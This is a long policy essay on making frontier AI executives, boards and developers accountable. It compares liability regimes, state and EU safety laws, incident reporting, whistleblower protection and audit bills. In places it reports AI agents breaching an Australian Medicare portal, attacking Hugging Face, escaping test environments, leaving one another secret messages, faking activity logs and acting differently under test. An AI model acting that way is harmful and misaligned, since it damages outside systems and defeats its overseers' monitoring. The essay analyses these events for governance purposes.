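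The regulators list the responsibilities that a firm has to allocate. The firm divides them among its senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Larger firms also draw up a map of how the responsibilities are divided. The regulator must approve each person before they take the post. If the firm later breaks a rule, the regulator looks up who was in charge of that area. It can fine or ban the manager if it proves that they did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. The original plan was to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped this before the regime started.

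The case of Carlos Abarca shows what "reasonable steps" means in practice. He was chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved millions of customers to a new computer system in April 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. TSB had relied on a supplier to build and run the system. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023 for not doing enough to check whether the supplier was ready. He should have tested the assurances he accepted, though he did not have to guarantee that the system would work. The chief executive in the earlier hospital example made a very similar mistake with her two-page summary.

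Such fines are rare. The best-known senior manager to face action is Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. They later banned him over a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95% of the senior managers surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. This is fairly weak evidence, because most people would probably give their own regulator that answer. Still, the regime puts into practice Dennis Thompson's proposal to name the responsible people in advance.

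British banking rules also handle succession better than the Accord does. After Huang's departure from Nvidia, the Accord gives his successor no written duties of her own. When a senior manager leaves a British bank, the next permanent holder of the post needs approval and gets a new statement of responsibilities, and the firm must arrange a proper handover.

### Convicting the person with the power to prevent it

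American food and drug law goes further, because courts can convict an executive who did not know about the offence. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. They warned the company, but when they returned in 1972, rodents were still getting at the food. Park said he had asked his staff about it, had heard that the manager in charge was dealing with it, and did not see what more he could have done.

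In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Park, a company executive who had been fined $250. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to show that he intended the violation or knew of it. An executive can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but having delegated the task is not enough, especially after a warning.

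Later sentences were heavier. Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company that caused a 2010 salmonella outbreak, were each sentenced to three months in jail. The outbreak made thousands of people ill, but prosecutors did not claim that the DeCosters knew the eggs were contaminated. In 2007, three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours over the company's misleading marketing and agreed to pay a total of $34.5 million.

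These cases are uncommon, and there is little good evidence that the doctrine makes companies safer. Purdue's record is discouraging, since the company pleaded guilty in 2020 to new federal crimes, some committed in the decade after its executives' convictions. Congress would also have to write the doctrine into an AI law, because the doctrine grew out of a food and drug statute that makes selling contaminated food an offence even without intent.

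If Congress did so, the main dispute would be over the powerlessness defence. A chief executive could argue that nobody knows how to guarantee the behaviour of a frontier model. The reply is that she could have chosen not to run it, which is reasonable if she had test results showing the danger but harsh if the behaviour was new to everyone.

### The board's duty to monitor

Directors have a weaker duty, though many frontier developers' boards already owe it. Most large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm, are incorporated in Delaware. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them of serious legal risks. They can breach this duty by setting up no such system at all, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring what it shows. Shareholders must prove bad faith, not just carelessness.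 The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim possibly the hardest in company law to win.

For two decades courts dismissed most shareholder claims that directors had failed to oversee their companies. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Listeria in its products had killed three people. Inspectors and the company's own tests had found problems for years, but the shareholders alleged that the board had no food-safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no rule that managers must report such findings. The company made only ice cream, so food safety was central to its survival. The court held that the company's general compliance with regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

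In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for aircraft safety, heard about safety mostly when managers chose to raise it, and treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem.

Blue Bell's case settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million. Insurers paid Boeing's settlement, and the money went to the company rather than the families of the dead. Directors almost never pay from their own pockets. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies had done so. Blue Bell's former chief executive, Paul Kruse, did pay $100,000, but after pleading guilty in 2023 to a food-safety misdemeanour.

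Boeing's board created a safety committee in 2019 and agreed in the settlement to add a director with aviation safety experience. But in January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. A committee can ask for reports, but its effect on safety depends on what happens on the factory floor and on whether anyone tells the committee about it.

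The risk of a model breaking into outside systems looks at least as central to a frontier developer as listeria was to Blue Bell. After the summer of 2026, directors could hardly claim that nobody had warned them. The Accord is voluntary, but if its board committee received an auditor's warning and did nothing, shareholders would have useful evidence for a *Caremark* claim. The duty still protects the company and its investors first, so a disaster that harms only outsiders and costs the company little might not produce a claim worth bringing.

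| Mechanism | Who answers | For what | To whom | On what evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Companies | Having controls and fixing problems | Their own board committees | Internal and auditors' reports | None specified |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certificates | Chief executive and finance chief | True reports and working controls | Market regulator and criminal courts | Signed statements and audited accounts | Civil penalties, fines, prison |
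| Senior Managers Regime | The manager named for the area | Taking reasonable steps | Financial regulators | Statements of responsibilities, firm's records | Fine or ban |
| Park doctrine | Officer with power to prevent the violation | The violation itself | Criminal courts | Inspections and proof of authority | Fine or up to a year in jail for a first offence |
| Delaware duty to monitor | Directors | Good-faith oversight | Shareholders, through a court | Board minutes and papers | Damages, usually paid by insurers |

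### What a safety certificate would state

No chief executive could honestly certify that a frontier model is safe. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't ask for the equivalent, since an executive certifies that the accounts are a fair picture, not that the company will stay solvent. An AI certificate should likewise cover what the company knows and how it found out. It would need to state:

- which version of the model it covers, where the company is running it or plans to, and when testing ended;
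- which dangerous abilities the company and outsiders tested for, what they found, and whether the model crossed a limit in the company's safety framework;
- which safeguards protect the model in training, internal use and public release, and which of them testers managed to get past;
- every known occasion on which the model left a test environment or used a system without permission, even if it did no damage;
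- any written objection from staff or evaluators, and the reason for going ahead anyway;
- that the executive has set up a reporting system to bring her these facts, has checked within the past 90 days that it works, and knows of nothing important missing from the certificate.

The named executive would sign the certificate before the company uses a new model internally and again before release, with updates every quarter. A certificate required only at release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which came from experimental models under test. The certificate would go to a public authority, because sending it only to a board committee would repeat the Accord's main weakness.

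If the chief executive in the hospital example had faced this requirement, the engineers' request for two more months would have counted as a written objection. She would have had to disclose it and explain why she refused. The manager who wrote "within tolerance" would have had to explain to the chief executive's lawyers why the summary omitted the request.

The last item on the list probably matters most. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, and the state alleges that the company had missed or ignored signs of escaped agents for weeks. A chief executive in that position could have honestly signed a statement that she knew of no incident, but she would have had much more trouble explaining why she believed her reporting system worked.

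Accountants have detailed standards for what counts as a "fair" picture of a company's finances. AI developers have no comparable standards, so two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model. Until standards improve, a court could punish false statements of fact in a certificate, such as an omitted test or a hidden incident, but could seldom punish a poor judgement about risk. Punishing false statements would still be useful, because outsiders currently lack these facts.

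### Trusts and foundations above the board

Anthropic and OpenAI have added bodies that are supposed to protect a public mission from investors. Both businesses are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so members of the public cannot.

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust in addition to its board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the trust has room for five trustees with no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to replace directors until the board did so. The seven founders control 50.1%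 of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, so investors who buy the public shares cannot outvote them.

The trust's independence is limited, though it looks powerful on paper. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and thinks the trust is more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. When Anthropic filed for its listing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Anthropic also used an exemption from the stock exchange's independence rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei,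 the chief executive's sister, on its board nominations committee. Stokel-Walker could not find a clear answer in the prospectus on who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

OpenAI's non-profit foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Since October 2025, a memorandum with California's attorney general has given the foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority to halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Because OpenAI made that commitment to a public official, someone outside the company can demand to know whether OpenAI is keeping it. But the chief executive, or someone he designates, still makes the ordinary decision to release a model. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, which weakens their independence, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only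 on the foundation's board.

A board's formal powers can also fail when it uses them. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid". Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about safety. Fortune (2026) describes a paper's argument that the directors put investors at risk and also weakened the safety mission they meant to protect, because the board members and researchers who cared most about safety left.

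OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff and investors. A committee that can stop a single release has a better chance of using its power, because employees don't have to choose between their chief executive and their jobs. But the committee still needs to hear about the problem in time. OpenAI's committee already had this authority during the Hugging Face attack, but if OpenAI's account is right, the company didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face called, so it couldn't have told the committee sooner.

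### Paperwork, scapegoats and concealment

Personal duties create paperwork, because executives who must sign a certificate ask their subordinates to sign certificates too, and lawyers write all of them. Some of this paperwork is useful evidence after a failure. In 2025 the British government proposed to halve the burden of the Senior Managers Regime, which suggests that even the government thought it had grown too heavy. For frontier AI the burden looks manageable, since only a handful of companies would be involved and a law could limit the duty to a few posts and a few decisions.

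Scapegoating is harder to prevent. Regulators fined TSB and its chief information officer, but not its chief executive. That may have been a fair division of responsibility, but a developer could exploit such a system by making a head of safety legally responsible without giving them the power to delay a launch. A law can reduce this risk by holding the person with the power to decide responsible, as *Park* does. Whoever can approve the release would have to sign, and could not pass the duty to someone more junior. The head of safety would answer only for the accuracy of the test reports. Scapegoats are also easier to recognise if everyone's responsibilities were written down before the accident.

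Concealment is the most serious of the three problems. An executive who can be punished for what she knows has a reason to learn less and to keep warnings out of writing. Requiring her to maintain a reporting system partly solves this, because staying ignorant can then be a breach. A law could also punish hiding an incident much more heavily than having one, and count a prompt report in the executive's favour. But these measures don't help if staff who know about a problem are afraid to speak. Staley, for example, was already a senior manager under the British regime when he tried to find out who had written to the Barclays board.

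## Published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for employees

Outsiders can hold an executive accountable for an incident only if they know it happened. In the summer of 2026, they mostly learned what frontier models had done because a victim noticed or the developer chose to tell them. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to write down their safety rules and report serious incidents. Some of these laws also protect employees who raise concerns.

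### How a company's own rules become law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and their results.

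Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside testers will spend two weeks trying to defeat a model's safeguards before release, but it releases the model after three days. The state's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. If the company had promised only "appropriate testing", the attorney general would have little to sue over. The law requires developers to describe their approach to each topic, but no official approves what they write, so even a lax framework can be lawful.

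*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the state deliberately trusts companies to design the safety measures because they hold most of the expertise. Meanwhile, the state gathers evidence for later laws. Public bodies are supposed to check the companies' claims, but so far they do little checking. California's Office of Emergency Services gets a confidential summary of the risks from each developer's internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks, but SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect anything.

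New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It differs mainly in who supervises developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, and large developers will help pay for it.

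The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out these duties in more detail. Companies that sign it must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and send their safety framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office.

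Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. European companies and their competitors still write many of their own rules, but a regulator reads them and can object. The public sees less than in California, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where that helps manage the risks.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
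|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| Whom it covers | Developers that train with over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers, with a similar $500 million threshold | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; heaviest duties presumed above 10^25 operations |
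| What they publish | Safety framework; transparency report for each model | The same | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

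### A company that interprets and rewrites its own rules

The first public dispute over a framework came within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. An attorney general who sued would have to prove what the company meant by that wording.

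A developer can also change its published safety framework. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and saw a serious risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to stop while others are close behind.

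Anthropic's main reason for replacing the pledge was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also found the science harder than it had expected in 2023. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and some of the strongest security measures seemed beyond what a single company could do without government help. In place of the pledge, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

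Chris Painter of the evaluation organisation METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on openness. But he thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Other critics pointed out that a pledge to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic gave up its pledge just as competition was making a pause expensive.

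Anthropic is probably right that stopping on its own would achieve little if its competitors caught up within months. But its 2023 pledge had no exception for competition, and people who trusted the company because of that pledge had no say in changing it. Anthropic did postpone training its next model in November, so it can still hold back, but nobody outside the company could have required it to.

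California's SB 53 would not have preserved the pledge. Anthropic had already published a separate document to comply with the law and kept its scaling policy voluntary, so it could make larger promises outside the document that the attorney general can enforce. Even if the pledge had been in the enforceable document, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text with a justification, because the law only requires a company to keep the promises currently in its document. A legislature that wants a pledge to pause to survive competition has to write the condition for pausing into the law.

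### The Medicare breach and the reporting deadlines

During an internal test on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around a block on Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. The files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and ministers called the impact relatively minor. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

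Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew a timeline from documents released to the Australian parliament. It shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, and that the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. That was 83 days after the breach, or 84 counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told the government it had spent the time after discovery "validating and investigating the facts".

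The table takes 12 August as the day OpenAI found out and asks when each law would have required a report.

| Law | When the clock starts | Latest date for a report | Does it cover the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | When the developer discovers the incident | 27 August | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, as the governor's office described it | 15 August | No, because it was not yet in force; probably not even if it had been |
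| EU Code of Practice | When the provider becomes aware that its model was involved | 17 August, if this was a serious cybersecurity breach | Doubtful |

The American laws probably don't cover the Medicare case because of how they define a "critical safety incident". Three of the four categories in SB 53 require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare agent defeated somebody else's controls, and the public facts don't show that it deceived OpenAI. Opening tables of health statistics also falls far short of a catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

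In Europe, the Act defines a serious incident as one that involves grave harm, for example to people's health or critical infrastructure. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits this case better. But the Act governs models that a company puts on the European market, and this was an internal agent operating in Australia.

Even a law that covered the breach would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it, and every reporting deadline in the table starts only after the company finds the incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly can therefore take longer to report an incident after it happens than one that monitors them well. A law would have to require monitoring to make companies find incidents sooner.

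The report would not have gone to the Australian government under any of the three laws, either. SB 53 lets California pass reports to its legislature, governor and state agencies and to the U.S. federal government, but does not mention the victim or foreign governments. The EU can share confidential information with non-EU countries only if it has an agreement with them.

Australia was not well prepared to receive the warning. Its systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called unacceptable. But staff at Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after it arrived. A reporting law needs an address that staff monitor day and night, and a rule about whom they must notify.

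### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July was more serious. Hugging Face found it first and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. A 15-day deadline would not have sped up OpenAI's announcement.

But OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. California, New York and Illinois define an incident the same way, and in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the attack against each element of the definition. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test had probably not been designed to provoke the agents' behavior. They were much less sure that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told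 legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Two weeks later, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That is much better evidence of deception than anyone outside OpenAI had on 10 August. It might not have changed the official's answer, because the question of catastrophic risk would remain. But a definition that depends on deception means the authority must know the results of an investigation before it can demand the report that might start one.

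Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report events that would change how outsiders see the risk, such as an unexpected security failure, whether or not anyone was hurt. A developer could send a short notice at once and a full report after it has contained the problem. Arnold and Llerena would also let the authority investigate, since SB 53 requires a report to include little more than the date, a brief description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

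SB 53's current threshold for reporting incidents is far too high. Mission Local found that the law also missed break-ins by agents from Anthropic and Meta. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law at all. A broader definition could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports, and the Office of Emergency Services stressed in a statement to Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, but the law covers so few companies that short notices of every unauthorised entry into an outside system should be manageable.

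OpenAI has moved towards this view. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. The Medicare breach fits that description fairly closely. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers. The legislature would still have to turn them into law.

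### How aviation investigates accidents and near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling TWA's.

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator will generally not impose a penalty, although this doesn't protect anyone who committed a crime or caused an accident. The scheme has collected more than two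 million reports.

An airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident. The Board's investigators can examine the wreckage, take the flight recorders and compel people to hand over records. The Board cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, but it makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must answer those addressed to it within 90 days. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and American law keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Witnesses therefore have less reason to hide their mistakes from the Board.

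Congress made the Board fully independent of the department in the 1970s, because an investigator may have to criticise the regulator. After the two 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the Board criticised the assumptions about pilots' reactions that Boeing had used and the regulator had accepted when it certified the aircraft.

By contrast, OpenAI itself decided to let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face attack, and it limited them to an 18-day period although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. An official investigator would have set its own questions, but METR and Redwood agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report contains a good deal about the agents but very little about the company.

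Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but better engines, navigation and training all contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reporting. Evidence is also harder to get for AI incidents. A plane crash is obvious and leaves wreckage, whereas an AI agent can break into a system without the owner noticing, as in Australia, and most of the evidence sits on the developer's servers. Since agents have already faked logs, an investigator would need records that the models cannot alter. Aviation's confidential reporting scheme may be easier to copy than its accident board, because engineers who see an agent escape a test without doing harm are in much the same position as the United crew in 1974.

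### Which employees the law protects

Almost everything the public knows about the Medicare breach began with OpenAI's own review. If the company had kept quiet, an employee would have been the most likely person to reveal the breach. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, and from using contracts to stop them from reporting. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

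Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in the report. If the employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard addresses the fear of retaliation better than a general promise of openness would.

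The main weakness is the narrow definition of who is protected. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In the hospital attack example, the engineers who tested the model would probably qualify, but a network technician who noticed strange traffic leaving the test environment probably would not, and neither would a contractor.

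The technician could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of any law. Breaking into someone else's computers may well qualify as one. But she would have the difficult task of working out which crime an AI agent's behaviour might amount to before deciding whether to risk her job. It would be harder still for her to get protection for reporting that a model is dangerous if no law had been broken.

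New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so staff there depend on the state's general labour law, which covers dangers to public safety as well as violations of the law. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and lets them report to an authority without telling the company first.

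The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would bring American law closer to Europe's. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses or a failure to deal with a substantial danger to the public, even if no specific AI law forbids what they report. Companies could not make people sign away these rights in an employment contract. To be protected, the technician would not need to be on the safety team or know which crime the agent had committed.

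## Independent audits and outside evaluators

Auditors are paid to look for dangers, and a good law gives them the right to see the records, while an employee has to notice a danger first and then risk her job to report it. The Accord asks each company to hire an outside auditor or evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not say who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different amounts of checking. She is right that the text omits these details, though her firm sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules.

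### Three jobs called an audit

People use the word "audit" for three jobs that need different skills and different access.

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. The auditor needs internal policies, test logs, records of who approved what, and interviews with staff. In the hospital example, the company could pass if its framework required a cyberattack test and a written summary for the chief executive before each launch, because it did both.

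In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges whether the framework is good enough. In the hospital case, she would want to know why one manager could call a risk "within tolerance", and what the tolerance was. She needs all the test results, including those omitted from the summary, and details of security and internal use. Ideally she would see the same facts about other developers. She also needs a standard to judge by, and experts agree on few standards for AI.

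Testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. They need a version with the safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to write attack code for them may write it for a criminal who has found a way around the refusals. They also learn more if they can train the model further, read the reasoning it writes before answering, and work for weeks rather than days. Casper and colleagues make a similar case in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Even with full access, testers can miss an ability, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

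Companies have mostly decided for themselves how much access to give outside evaluators. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

### What the House bill would require

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a July bill from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, has the most detailed American plan for outside checks. It separates compliance audits from adequacy reviews and imposes them on different groups of companies.

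The bill's compliance audits apply to "large" frontier developers, which have over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Because the revenue threshold is low, the bill would cover a laboratory with rich investors and few customers. California's law has a revenue threshold of $500 million, so most of its duties would not apply to that laboratory.

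Each large developer would hire a third party every year to check that it had followed its framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor could see the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, though the company could make it read documents on the premises and restrict its note-taking. The report would have to explain any material departure from the framework. It would also assess whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real power, which could reveal that a head of safety takes the blame but cannot delay a launch. The company would publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

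"Very large" developers, the bill's top tier, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. Its work would extend to models that only the company's own staff use. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the government at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to get the wording softened first. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether those fixes were enough. If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order.

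The bill covers testing in less detail. An applicant for a licence must describe the benchmarks and methods it will use, and it can demand access to the company's systems. But no clause requires an IVO to test each new model before release.

The standard for an adequacy review is the weakest part of the plan. Under it, safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an assessor thinks a model has a one in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people. On average that is a tenth of a death, which almost any useful product would outweigh. If the true chance is one in 100, the average is ten deaths, and no current method can reliably tell those two chances apart. Another assessor might think no commercial benefit justifies a risk to people who never agreed to it. The bill would leave a private firm to settle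 this political question, unless the official who writes the detailed rules settles it first.

A developer could pay up to $1 million a day for breaking its own framework, refusing access, missing a report or misleading the government about an assessment. But the bill sets no penalty for a developer that gets a bad assessment, replies on time and fixes too little. The official in charge could write rules on when fixes are compulsory. Without such rules, the pressure to fix problems comes from publicity and the threat of an emergency order.

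The IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But after a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. There is a case for this immunity, because few small research organisations would assess a model if one mistake could expose them to billions of dollars in claims, but it also means that an IVO that is merely careless risks little more than its licence.

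In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing methods, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked its sponsors to clarify parts of the auditing provisions. One of these parts lets the Attorney General request the full version of an IVO's report but only a redacted version of a compliance audit.

### An office created in one line

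Almost all of this depends on a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license the IVOs, set minimum standards for frameworks, receive incident reports and read what companies had redacted. The bill creates the post in one line of its definitions. It gives the office no budget and no special power to hire technical experts, and the fees the office can charge developers cover only the cost of a public register. The under secretary would still have to write three sets of rules within 180 days.

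Critics find this hard to take seriously, and the changes since the bill's June draft support their view. The July bill does not mention the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* shows that the June draft formally established the centre and gave it part of the work. That draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for three years.

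The Secretary of Commerce would choose the under secretary without the Senate vote that the department's other under secretaries require. Independence is already an issue at the department's AI testing centre, where staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### Whether stronger state laws would survive

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

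The timing is also awkward, because developers would get at least a year to publish their frameworks and arrange a first audit, while the ban on state rules has no such delay. The Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their replacements were ready.

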